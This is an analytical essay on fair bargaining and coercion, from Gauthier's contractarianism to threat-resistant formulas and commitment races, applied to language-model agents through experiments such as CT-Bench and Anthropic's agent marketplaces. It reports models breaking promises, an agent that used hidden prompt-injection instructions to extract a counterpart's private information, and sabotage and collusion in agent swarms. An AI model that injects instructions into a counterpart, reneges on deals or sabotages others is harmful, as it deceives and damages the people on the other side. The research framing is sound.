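David Gauthier tried to exclude coercion while letting the parties know their own identities and strengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* places him in a tradition, going back to Thomas Hobbes, that derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to. His parties must start from positions that satisfy a proviso adapted from John Locke, which forbids bettering oneself by making others worse off than they would be in one's absence.

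The proviso removes only some bargaining advantages. Suppose that A alone on the channel would get 4 and B alone would get 0, because B needs A to relay its messages. A cannot bargain with the threat of jamming, which would leave B with −3, because jamming violates the proviso. But A can still use the 4 it would get alone as its starting point. Gauthier's rule for dividing the gain, *minimax relative concession*, keeps the largest proportional concession as small as possible. A could claim at most 10, leaving B with 0, and B could claim at most 6, leaving A with 4. At a split of 7 to 3, each has conceded 3 of the 6 between its highest claim and its starting point. Any other split would require one side to concede more than half. In 2013 Gauthier gave up the idea of morality as a bargain and instead compared each party's share of its possible gain, which again gives 7 and 3 in this example.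 Under both approaches, A gets less than the 8 it could extort and more than the 5 that Rawls's chooser would prefer.

Gauthier also had a practical reason for the proviso. His theory has to show that rational people would keep the rules they agree to, and he thought people would not reliably keep terms they had accepted under coercion. Contractarians usually rule out force on similar grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if one party may use violence, the threatened party is in much the same position with a contract as without one, and the agreement gives it no security.

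The standard reply to Rawls and Gauthier also concerns compliance, but by the stronger party. If A can bind itself to jam, it could reopen the matter and get 8 a round instead of 5. A purely self-interested A would need some reason to keep a rule that ignores its power and leaves it 3 a round worse off. If morality is supposed to benefit everyone, as this tradition holds, its terms seemingly must reflect what each party could get without them. Many accepted institutions work that way. For example, an employer and a union bargain over wages knowing what a strike would cost each of them, and few people regard the resulting agreement as void for that reason.

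This reply explains why unequal terms may last, but doesn't show that they are fair. It also has consequences that most of its defenders don't want. Hobbes thought life without government was so bad that people would give a ruler nearly all their rights to escape it. By that reasoning, a bad enough starting point could justify tyranny. And if an agent's share depends on what it can contribute or destroy, an agent that can do neither gets nothing. Critics of contractarianism object that this leaves out severely disabled people and animals.

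The strength of the reply depends on who will live under the norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, some theorists want rules that would hold even if everyone were selfish, because such rules survive the worst case. Others object that people who can trust one another would find those rules wasteful. Agents strongly disposed to split equally could keep to 5 and 5 even if one of them had a jammer. But a selfish newcomer with a jammer could ask for 8, and the others would need some way of refusing.

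### Formulas that reward threats less

When agents settle disputes by formula, the choice of formula affects what they do before bargaining starts. The *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, agrees with Nash's 1953 theory when two agents can transfer payoff. It splits the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the agents reach the largest possible total and divide it equally. In the competitive part, each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and the weaker agent transfers half of the resulting difference to the stronger. In the jamming game, the total is 10 and the difference is 6, so A gets 10/2 + 6/2 = 8 and B gets 10/2 − 6/2 = 2.

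When there are more than two agents, groups can threaten too. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* studies a model in which every set of players selects a joint threat and a rule determines the settlement. For games with transferable payoffs, two axioms single out one rule, which is closely related to the Shapley value. The Shapley value gives each agent the amount it adds to a group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join. In such a model, the nineteen houses could answer the battery house with a joint threat, such as disconnecting it.

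The coco value is efficient and easy to calculate, but it gives agents a reason to invent ways of hurting one another. Diffractor raises this objection in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, using the example of an agent that gains a new option it does not care about but the other agent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value entitles the first agent to $500 for leaving the option unused, so agents can profit from developing such options without ever using them.

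Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom that sounds harmless, that gaining an extra option should never reduce an agent's share. Suppose A could only jam, and B had a button that gave A 8 and B 2. B would press it, because it would otherwise get at most −3. If A then regained the option of working, the axiom would require that A still get at least 8, even though it could now stop jamming. The same argument guarantees B at least 2, so the coco value is the only possible result. The axiom is flawed because B's willingness to give 8 to a machine that cannot stop jamming does not commit it to giving 8 to an agent that can stop. In some games, an extra option should also reduce an agent's share. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Sensible opponents will swerve for a driver whose car has never had a steering wheel. If that driver gains the ability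 to steer, opponents can demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

The disagreement point could instead be what the agents would really do if talks failed, with each choosing its best response to the other. In the jamming game both would work, so the split is 5 to 5. This is less helpful in Chicken, because "A swerves" and "B swerves" are both equilibria and each driver prefers a different one. Diffractor admits to having no principled way to choose between several such points. A reader of the post objected that if agents can choose in advance how they will behave when talks fail, and others can predict the choice, then driving straight may be the best policy an agent can adopt. The threat would then be a realistic fallback. The same reader suggested using whatever happens when bargaining actually breaks down, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that agreement prevents.

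Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, for random-order surplus extraction. Suppose A moves first. For each of its moves, A works out the most that B could earn by replying selfishly. A promises B that amount for choosing the reply with the highest combined payoff instead, and keeps the rest. A picks the move that leaves it the most, and B then gets what remains of the largest combined payoff available in the whole game. Each agent's ROSE value is the average of what it gets when A moves first and what it gets when B moves first.

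If A works, B's selfish reply earns B 5 and the total is 10, so A can keep 5. If A jams, B's best reply earns B −3 and the total is 0, so A can keep only 3. A therefore works, and each gets 5. The result is the same when B moves first, so the ROSE value is 5 for each. A stronger jammer would not help A, because each extra unit of harm lowers the total by as much as it lowers what A must promise B.

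The protection fails when A can make the harm depend on B's reply. Suppose B can also hand over 3 units of its output while it works, which gives A 8 and B 2. A builds a device that jams unless B hands them over. If A moves first and switches the device on, B's best selfish reply is to hand over the 3 units, and A gets 8. If B moves first, it works without handing anything over, A's best reply is to work too, and both get 5. Averaged over the two orders, A gets 6.5 and B gets 3.5. The device is still worth building, though in this case it gives A less than the coco value would have.

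The ROSE value also removes most of the reward for being needed. Under it, a baker who has already baked a loaf, and can only give it to a customer or throw it away, gets about a cent for it, however much the customer wants it. On the power line, helping costs the battery house 5 and is worth 38 to the nineteen others. If the nineteen bargain as one party and a failed deal just means an ordinary bad evening, Nash's solution and the coco value both split the gain of 33 equally, leaving the battery house 16.5 ahead. Under the ROSE value, the others pay it 5 to cover its cost and keep all 33. An owner who expected this might never buy a battery unless the houses agreed on a price first.

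The theory also has gaps. Diffractor proved that when one of two agents can only pay, the ROSE value is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, but found no equally convincing proof for two agents that can both act. With three or more agents, the value must be averaged over every order in which they could move, which quickly becomes unwieldy to calculate. If the agents cannot transfer payoff, a single game may have several ROSE solutions, and they would have to bargain over which to use. The proposal is best read as evidence that a formula can make some threats less effective, but agents would still have to agree to use it.

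### When the jammer breaks

Suppose A and B have agreed on payoffs of 8 for A and 2 for B. Each round both work, and B transfers 3 to A. Then A's jammer breaks and A can only work, which leaves just the top row of the payoff table. B still does better by working than by jamming, so the new disagreement point and the new split are both (5, 5).

B would want to reopen the deal at once, but it doesn't need A's agreement to new terms. If it stops paying, both will go on working and B will get 5 instead of 2. B paid only to avoid getting −3, which is no longer a risk, and A has nothing to offer that would make it continue. B might go on paying for a while if it expected A to repair the jammer and punish it for having stopped.

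A partial loss of power has a smaller effect. The table keeps A's cost of jamming at 2 and varies the harm to B.

| Harm to B if A jams | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |

When the harm is 2, A can hurt B only by hurting itself as much, so it has no threat advantage. B therefore has a reason to reopen the deal whenever it finds a better shield, even one that doesn't make it entirely safe. Likewise, A has a reason to reopen an equal deal if it gains power. If the two had settled on 5 and 5 while A was harmless, and A then acquired a jammer that does 8 units of harm, A would ask for new terms.

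An outside enforcer could hold B to the original contract. If the fine for breaking it were a single payment of 12, B would pay and leave whenever more than four rounds remained, because it loses 3 in each round under the contract. A large enough fine would keep B in the contract, but the contract would then rest on the enforcer's power instead of A's, and B would still be paying for protection against a jammer that no longer exists.

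A will find it hard to disarm voluntarily because B could renegotiate later. With ten rounds to go, the jammer is worth 30 to A. A might agree to scrap it if B promised to keep paying 3 a round, but B would have no reason to keep that promise once the jammer was gone. A would need the 30 at once, or an enforcer it trusts. Without either, A keeps the jammer, even though scrapping it would save A the upkeep and B the need to guard against it. A would spend up to 3 a round to keep it working, and B would spend up to 3 a round on a shield that made it useless. This spending comes out of the 10 that the two produce together.

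So Gauthier and his critics can both be right about compliance. While A can jam, B has no profitable way out of the coerced terms, and A has a reason to overturn equal terms. Once A can no longer jam, B has a reason to overturn the coerced terms, and A has no profitable way out of equal ones. For AI agents, these incentives may change quickly if a software update can remove or create a weapon.

### Does the weaker party consent?

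By the baseline test, B did not consent to the split of 8 to 2, because refusing would have brought it −3, whereas it would have had 5 if A had carried on working. In the version with the relay, A alone gets 4 and B alone gets 0. If A refuses to work with B, B gets what it would have had if A did not exist, so under the same test B's signature on the split of 7 to 3 counts as consent, even though A is in a much stronger position.

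Some people will find that answer too generous to A. The question matters outside game theory because law and politics rest so much on consent. Pozen and Levinson observe in *Disconsents* (2026) that nearly every legal right and duty in classical liberalism's ideal society arises from some form of consent, and that most international law presupposes the consent of states. International law makes a distinction similar to the one in the baseline test. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force is void, but economic pressure generally does not void one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism calls this a fine line, since an agent facing extreme poverty may have as little choice as one facing violence.

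The best argument for accepting such signatures is that a rule against them, though meant to protect weak agents, would keep them from cooperating with anyone stronger. If B's approval could never count because A is stronger, the two could make no valid deal, and B would get 0 instead of 3. This argument assumes that A did not shape B's alternatives. If A had earlier bought every other relay to make B depend on it, A would be partly responsible for B's 0, and a test that considers only the moment of signing would miss that. The baseline therefore has to account for what the stronger party did earlier to shape the weaker party's alternatives.

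Some agreements leave out the weaker party. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills reinterpret the social contract as a real historical arrangement by which men maintained power over women, and white people over others. They use the idea to explain and condemn domination. A group of AI agents could likewise freely agree on how to treat another agent without consulting it. Their consent would give the excluded agent no reason to accept the terms.

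Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, raises a different problem, which remains even if the stronger party means well. He asks how someone with a lot of control over another can respect the other's wishes when they can manipulate any sign that they are doing so, perhaps without intending to. A babysitter who wants a child to agree to bedtime can influence what the child wants as well as what it says. An agent that supplies most of another agent's information has the same kind of influence. It could lead the other to approve a split of 8 to 2 without making any threat, and the approval would pass the baseline test.

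One response is to avoid large differences of power in the first place. People at the top of organisations have trouble finding honest advisers even when they want them, because flatterers can learn to sound frank, and trying harder may only produce better flattery. But some differences can't be removed without harm, since a carer who gave up all power over a small child would be abandoning it. Between agents with different owners, the stronger one can at least give up control over what happens if the weaker one refuses. For example, A could place the jammer under a third party's control and guarantee B its 5 whatever B answers. B's approval of any other split would then be free of that threat, although A might still have shaped B's idea of a good split.

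## Language-model agents bargaining from unequal positions

Nash's theory assumes that both sides bargain equally well and know what each would get without a deal. Either assumption may fail for language-model agents, so their agreements may differ from what the theory predicts from their positions. Experiments can measure the difference, but they need to separate three kinds of inequality that often occur together.

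A house that can do without the power line has a better *outside option* than its neighbours. A house whose agent runs on a better model has more *skill*, and may get better terms than a neighbour in the same position. The battery house has the *power to harm*. Under the baseline test, consent is compatible with unequal outside options but not with threats of harm. Skill is harder to classify, because an agent that bargains badly is still free to refuse, but its owner may never learn that better terms were available.

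### A game in which one player can manage alone

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game that varies the outside option. Two agents, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. The start and goal squares are green, and the other fourteen are half red and half blue. Moving onto a square uses one chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green. An agent scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

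The layout of the colours determines who needs whom.

| Board type | Number of boards | Who can finish without help |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Both |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Neither; each needs two chips from the other |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Red; Blue needs at least one chip from Red |

On an asymmetric board, only Red has an outside option. The shortest route takes six moves, so if Red has a six-move route over red squares, it can finish alone with 10 chips left and score 70. Blue scores 0 on its own. Suppose Blue needs only one red chip and the agents can exchange chips directly.

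| Deal | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 |
| Red gives one chip for nothing | 65 | 75 |
| One red chip for one blue chip | 70 | 70 |
| One red chip for eight blue chips | 105 | 35 |

Any of these deals raises the total from 70 to 140. The one-for-one swap looks fair but gives Blue the whole gain. Nash's solution would divide the gain equally by having Blue give eight chips for one. Even that trade passes the baseline test, because refusing it would leave Blue no worse off than before.

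### Promises and contracts

In the main version of the game, the agents cannot exchange chips directly. Instead, each can promise to pay for a certain number of the other's moves, which Wyse and colleagues call "pay for partner". The promise is not binding, so when the other agent reaches a square it covers, the promising agent decides again whether to pay. It loses 5 points if it pays, and the researchers had told every agent to care only about its own score. They tested six models, all from 2025, and had each play against a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

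The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. If the agents did not agree within eight turns, they played without one. The contracts took three forms:

- A *tile contract* lists squares and says who will pay for each. A separate model, the judge, writes the terms up as a structured record, and both agents must confirm it. A program then moves the chips automatically, and an agent that has run out of the chips it owes scores 0.
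- A *natural-language contract* covers the same kind of terms, but nobody writes them up. At every move, the judge rereads the negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- A *points contract* fixes how many points, from 0 to 20, each agent will give the other if it reaches its own goal. It does not oblige Red to help Blue, but if Blue has promised more than 5 points, Red profits from giving up a chip that Blue needs to finish.

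The judge made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts, but those contracts still did badly. On mutually dependent boards, both agents finished in 46% of games with a natural-language contract, 61% without any contract and 79% with a tile contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 of the two squares each agent needed, so the agents still had to arrange the rest during play. They made fewer of these arrangements under natural-language contracts, and when they declined one, they nearly always gave the existing contract as the reason.

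### What the outside option was worth

Without contracts, no model brought both agents above what they could score alone on any asymmetric board. With Llama Maverick, both agents still finished on 95% of the 80 boards, including at least 36 of the 40 asymmetric ones. Blue beats its solo score of 0 whenever it finishes, so Red gained nothing in those games. Red had helped for free, or for no more than it lost by helping, although its instructions said to cooperate only when it would strictly benefit. GPT-4.1 more often made the opposite mistake and left a large gain unclaimed, with both copies finishing in only 43% of games.

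On asymmetric boards, tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% compared with no contract, while Red's did not change significantly. On 49% of those boards, the contract assigned each agent the same number of squares. Red could veto a contract and could manage without Blue, but it did not use either advantage to get better terms.

Points contracts were much less equal. Only one agent stood to receive any points on 39% of asymmetric boards, and on 74% for the two Qwen models. In one negotiation, a GPT-4.1 agent playing Red demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, with nothing promised in return. Wyse and colleagues label such contracts "winner takes all", which overstates what Red wins. If Blue needs one chip and Red supplies it, a contract for 18 points leaves Red with 83 and Blue with 57, so Red gets 13 of the 70 points gained. Contracts are limited to 20 points, so even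 the harshest would give Red a gain of only 15.

Red did best with take-it-or-leave-it offers, which led to contracts that promised it an average of 7.4 more points than Blue, though Red collects its points only if Blue finishes. The agents chose their own tactics, so Red may have made some of these offers in games where Blue would have conceded anyway. Red also always opened the negotiation, and it secured about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where the two positions were equal, so part of its success came from speaking first.

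A test with GPT-4.1 gives better evidence that the outside option itself had some effect. The researchers either showed both agents each other's position, chips and best route, or hid this information from both. On asymmetric boards, Red gained 12.9 net points from negotiation when it could see how much Blue needed it, and 5.1 when it could not.

### Why the stronger agent so rarely profited

One reason is that, under pay for partner, Blue can reward Red only by covering squares that Red steps on. Red's own route is red all the way to the goal, and Blue has no red chips, so it cannot cover any of that route. To gain from a deal, Red usually has to find a new route over blue squares and get Blue to cover more of them than Red covers in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models often fail to work out the contract and the new route together. The prompts may have made this harder, because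 they showed Red a best route that it could complete without help.

Red also takes a risk by leaving that route, because it may have to turn back or get stuck if Blue breaks its promise. Red has 70 points to lose, while Blue has none. A tile contract removes this risk. In another version of the experiment, the agents exchange chips immediately, which removes both the risk and the need for a new route. The table shows the share of asymmetric boards on which each agent scored more than it could alone, averaged over the six models.

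| Contract | Pay for partner | Direct exchange of chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Tile | 6% | 17% |
| Natural-language | 9% | 13% |
| Points | 10% | 26% |

Letting the agents exchange chips directly made more difference than any contract, and once they could do so, no type of contract clearly improved on having none. But 20% is still low, because on every asymmetric board, trading two blue chips for each red one would have left both agents better off.

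The points contract should have solved the problem under pay for partner as well, since Red can keep to its own route and the program collects what Blue owes. GPT-4.1 accepted every points contract, but there was no asymmetric board on which both of its copies ended above their solo scores. Across all boards, the share of games in which both finished rose only from 43% to 46%. The contract rewarded Red for Blue's success, but the agents still had to arrange the covered moves separately, and they mostly didn't.

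An equal contract can even hurt Red. Red finishes with or without Blue, so it will have to hand over any points it promises. If each agent promises the other 10 points and Red then gives up one chip, Red ends with 65 points, less than the 70 it could have had alone. Agents that treat equal promises as the natural terms ignore Red's outside option.

Agents also misjudged what they could do alone. In one game on a mutually dependent board, a GPT-4.1 agent playing Blue insisted that it could finish without help by a longer route, though no such route exists on these boards. Red accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer, and the two agreed to trade three chips for three. Blue would have scored 0 without a deal, but both agents believed it could finish alone, and that belief shaped the negotiation.

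Excessive generosity explains some of the results. In the version with direct exchange, both Llama models often made trades that brought them nothing, which Wyse and colleagues attribute to overly pro-social behaviour. But generosity cannot explain the many games in which Blue did not finish even though Red had a contract that would pay it for helping. Weak planning explains those games better, so stronger models may use their positions more fully, both rescuing more Blues and charging them more.

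The experiment has other limits. It had only two players, so Blue could never look for another supplier of red chips. Agents had no reputation to protect because each game was separate. Most models played each board only once. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the ranking of the contract types stayed the same.

### When one side stops needing the other

The need for cooperation can also end partway through a game. On some mutually dependent boards, both squares next to the goal have the same colour. The agent that holds chips of that colour needs help early on, but once it has secured its own way to the goal, it can refuse to spend chips on the other agent's last steps. Agents in this position broke 30% of their promises at those squares without a contract and 21% with a points contract. The rate was probably lower with the contract because they could then earn something if the other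 agent finished.

The two agents consented to their promises, since they made them when each needed the other, but many of the promises were not kept once that need was gone. Rewarding the advantaged agent for the other's success helped somewhat. A tile contract removes the decision, because the program moves the chip whether or not the agent still has a reason to give it up.

### Skill when positions are equal

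Most of CT-Bench pairs copies of one model, which are equally skilled, so it tests the effect of the outside option more than the effect of skill. In a smaller experiment, Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the weaker Qwen-3-30B on mutually dependent boards, where neither agent can finish alone. The weaker model did better. When Qwen moved first and there was no contract, it scored 51.5 on average and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Under tile contracts, Qwen scored 65.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 48.5. A capable agent that keeps its promises can therefore lose to a less capable one that breaks them, unless something enforces the deal.

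Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining skill in a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in the office's chat system, and closed deals without checking with the employees they represented. In the run whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

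Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew who had which model. Each person's goods, budget and price limits were the same in every run, so the comparison separates the effect of an agent's skill from the effect of the person's outside option.

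People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. The price estimates come from completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising partners.

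The owners hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as even, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. After they saw the results of all the runs, 17 of them preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap things with colleagues, and people might examine a salary or a lease more closely.

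All these deals pass the baseline test, since an owner whose agent refused would have kept the item or the money. The owners had also agreed in advance to let an agent act for them. But they could not agree to the size of a disadvantage they did not know about. A house whose agent bargained badly over the evening rule might therefore keep its poor terms for years, unlike a side that pays under threat, because nothing would prompt its owner to reopen them.

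### Model against instructions

In the 2025 market, owners who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not clearly get better terms. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was not significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled trial. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their taste in reading. Their agents then traded on a common floor. Anthropic reran the trading on every floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

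According to figures from the French technology site Clubic, there were 201 participants. Half the agents were told to be "ruthless", and the other half were also told to make sure everyone went home with a book. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents using Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents using Haiku. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. So a rule to consider others changed what the agents did and slightly lowered the average score for the people they served.

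However, the score is based on Claude's ranking of the books for each person. When participants ranked ten books themselves, Anthropic found that the agent's order agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent can therefore bargain very well for a book that its owner does not much want. Anthropic thinks the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and telling an agent to be ruthless does not give it that knowledge.

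Instructions matter more when people work on them. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so any difference in skill had to come from the prompts. Every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and NDTV Profit reports a later total of more than 180,000.

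Another model scored each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy for the other side's needs. Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often but claimed less in the deals they made, while dominant agents claimed more. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, the warm agents still did better overall. This can happen because an agent that presses for the best terms loses some deals when every party can refuse. Suppose a warm agent closes nine deals out of ten and earns 5 from each, while a tough one closes six and earns 7 from each. The warm agent earns 45 in total and the tough one 42. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways too.

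These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The contestants could test their prompts against other agents and had five days to prepare the final version, whereas Anthropic's employees gave their instructions in an interview of under ten minutes. All the contestants' agents also used the same model, which removed differences between models, the factor that Anthropic found most important.

One of the most effective agents in the competition used *prompt injection*. According to Clubic, it hid instructions in its messages that led the other agent to reveal private information. This tactic does not make refusing a deal any worse for the other side, so the resulting deal passes the baseline test. But it interferes with the other agent's ability to decide whether to refuse, and an owner would have good reason to reject the result. Anthropic is considering how far an agent should trust its counterpart,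 among other questions, for a set of "negotiating norms", according to NDTV Profit, which cites the Financial Times.

### The power to harm

None of these bargaining studies tested how agents bargain when one can harm the other. A seller in Anthropic's market could turn down an offer but could not damage the buyer's goods, and the agents in Vaccaro's competition could at most walk away. In CT-Bench, an agent can break a promise but cannot destroy the other's chips or block its path. The near-equal tile contracts are therefore not evidence that an agent with a jammer would refrain from using it.

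Language-model agents sometimes harm one another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports sabotage, collusion and failures of coordination in experiments with swarms of Claude agents. Sabotage becomes a bargaining threat only when an agent offers to refrain from it in return for something.

A small change to CT-Bench would test for that. The experimenter could put both agents on an independent board, where each can score 70 alone, and let Red burn two of its own chips to destroy eight of Blue's. If Red carried out this threat, it would lose 10 points and Blue would lose 40. If Red can commit itself to the threat, Nash's theory implies that Blue would give Red half the difference, or 15 points, to prevent it. The experimenter could see whether Red demands points and whether Blue hands them over, then remove Red's option in a later game and see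 whether Blue still does so.

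## Commitments made before bargaining

People find it hard to bind themselves to a threat or a promise, and harder to prove to others that they have done so. Both may be easier for software agents, because an owner can fix an agent's behaviour in code and let others read it before anyone bargains. This can make a fair norm stable without a contract or an enforcer, but it can also let one agent impose a one-sided demand. The agent that commits does not need the other's approval in either case.

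### A program that cooperates only with its copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

In the evening dilemma between two houses, if both owners submit Tennenholtz's program, the texts match, both agents hold back, and each gets 1. If one owner submits a different program, the other house draws freely and the owner who deviated gets at most 0. The two copies of Tennenholtz's program form a *program equilibrium*, in which no owner can gain by changing their own program alone. This works even when the game is played only once, so it does not depend on the threat of later retaliation.

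The program is fragile because an extra space in the other program's text makes the two count as different, even if they behave identically. Later designs respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. One of them, which Critch and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two copies both find the proof if the length limit is large enough, although this seems circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used simulation instead. His program usually simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move, but with a small probability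 it cooperates without running the simulation, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

### The guaranteed floor

Mutual cooperation is only one of many program equilibria. An agent's *floor* is the best payoff it can still get when the others do their worst to it. For agent *i* it is

*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s strategies of *i*'s payoff).

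An agent's floor is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. With two agents that can randomise, this equals the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Tennenholtz proved that any strategies that give every agent at least its floor can result from a program equilibrium. All the agents submit the same program, which assigns each agent its strategy. If one submits a different program, the others' programs detect this and hold it to its floor.

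In the evening dilemma, each house's floor is 0. Suppose the common text makes B hold back every time and A hold back with probability 0.4. A then expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3, and B expects 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. If B's owner submits a different program, A draws freely and B gets at most 0, so B's owner does better by keeping to the text. With readable code, this arrangement is just as stable as the equal one, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other.

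*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea from programs to conditional commitments of any kind. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Each side's commitment has to respond to the other side's commitment, not to the action that results from it. Otherwise there may be no consistent outcome, as when two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50.

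Their theorem covers every game between two players with finitely many actions. With a rich enough set of commitments, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their floors can be an equilibrium. This includes results that require a shared lottery. In one of their games, each player can fight or relinquish a prize:

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
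| A relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each agent's floor is 2. If a fair coin decides who relinquishes, each expects 5. They can toss the coin without trusting each other. For example, each can pick 0 or 1 at random, and A gets the prize if the numbers match. But a lottery that gives A the prize 80% of the time, with expected payoffs of 8 for A and 2 for the other agent, can also be an equilibrium.

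Kalai and colleagues call these commitments voluntary because each player may still play without one, but that is a weaker condition than consent. In the game above, a player that refuses the 8-and-2 lottery gets 2, the same as if nobody could commit, so accepting counts as consent. In the jamming game, B gets 5 when both agents simply work, but its floor is −3. If payments are possible, terms that leave B with −2 can be stable, and B would accept them only because refusing leads to the jamming. For a house on the power line, the floor could be what it gets if the other nineteen houses overload the line every evening.

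### Demands that add up to twelve

A commitment can also be a plain demand. Suppose A and B can divide 10 but get nothing if they fail to agree. A's owner programs it never to accept less than 7 and shows B the code. B can now get at most 3. A did not ask B for permission, and B had no chance to object. A has given itself the advantage that the contract procedure gave to the agent chosen to propose. Accepting 3 would still pass the baseline test, which protects B from punishment but not from a bad offer.

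Now suppose that B's owner, who considers equal shares fair, has already programmed B never to accept less than 5. The two demands add up to 12, so both agents get nothing, even though B's demand was reasonable. Either commitment would have worked if the other agent had stayed flexible.

To see why agents would take this risk, suppose each can either commit to demanding 7 or wait. If both wait, they split equally. If only one commits, the other accepts 3.

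| | B waits | B commits to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| A commits to 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that B commits. A expects 7(1 − *q*) from committing and 5(1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 5 − 2*q* from waiting, so committing is better if *q* is below 0.4. If each commits with probability 0.4, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. They then clash 16% of the time, and each expects 4.2 instead of the 5 it would get if both waited.

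An agent avoids this gamble if it can show its commitment before the other decides, since the other then does best to wait and take 3. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first. In such a *commitment race*, agents may bind themselves before they have thought through their demands or learned what the others will insist on.

### Whether to yield to the first mover

If A is already bound to 7, the argument for yielding is that B gets 3 by yielding and 0 by refusing, and refusing can't undo A's commitment. The argument against yielding is that A may have committed only because it expected B to yield. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, points out that a side that always adapts to the other's proposal lets the other demand any share it likes. If A can read B's program before choosing a demand,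 B is better off with a program that refuses anything below 5, because A would then get 5 by demanding 5 and nothing by demanding 7.

Which argument applies depends on what A knew when it committed. B benefits from a policy of refusing if A learns of the policy before committing. If A committed before it could learn of the policy, or without checking for one, refusing lowers B's payoff by 3 and gains B nothing in that encounter, though it may discourage others who hear of the refusal.

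B can also choose something in between, such as a program that accepts 3 with probability 0.7. A's demand for 7 then earns it 4.9 on average, slightly less than the 5 it would get from an equal split, so an A that reads B's program has no reason to make the demand. If A has committed without reading the program, B still gets 2.1 on average. B must refuse larger demands more often. To deter a demand for 9, it must accept less than five times in nine.

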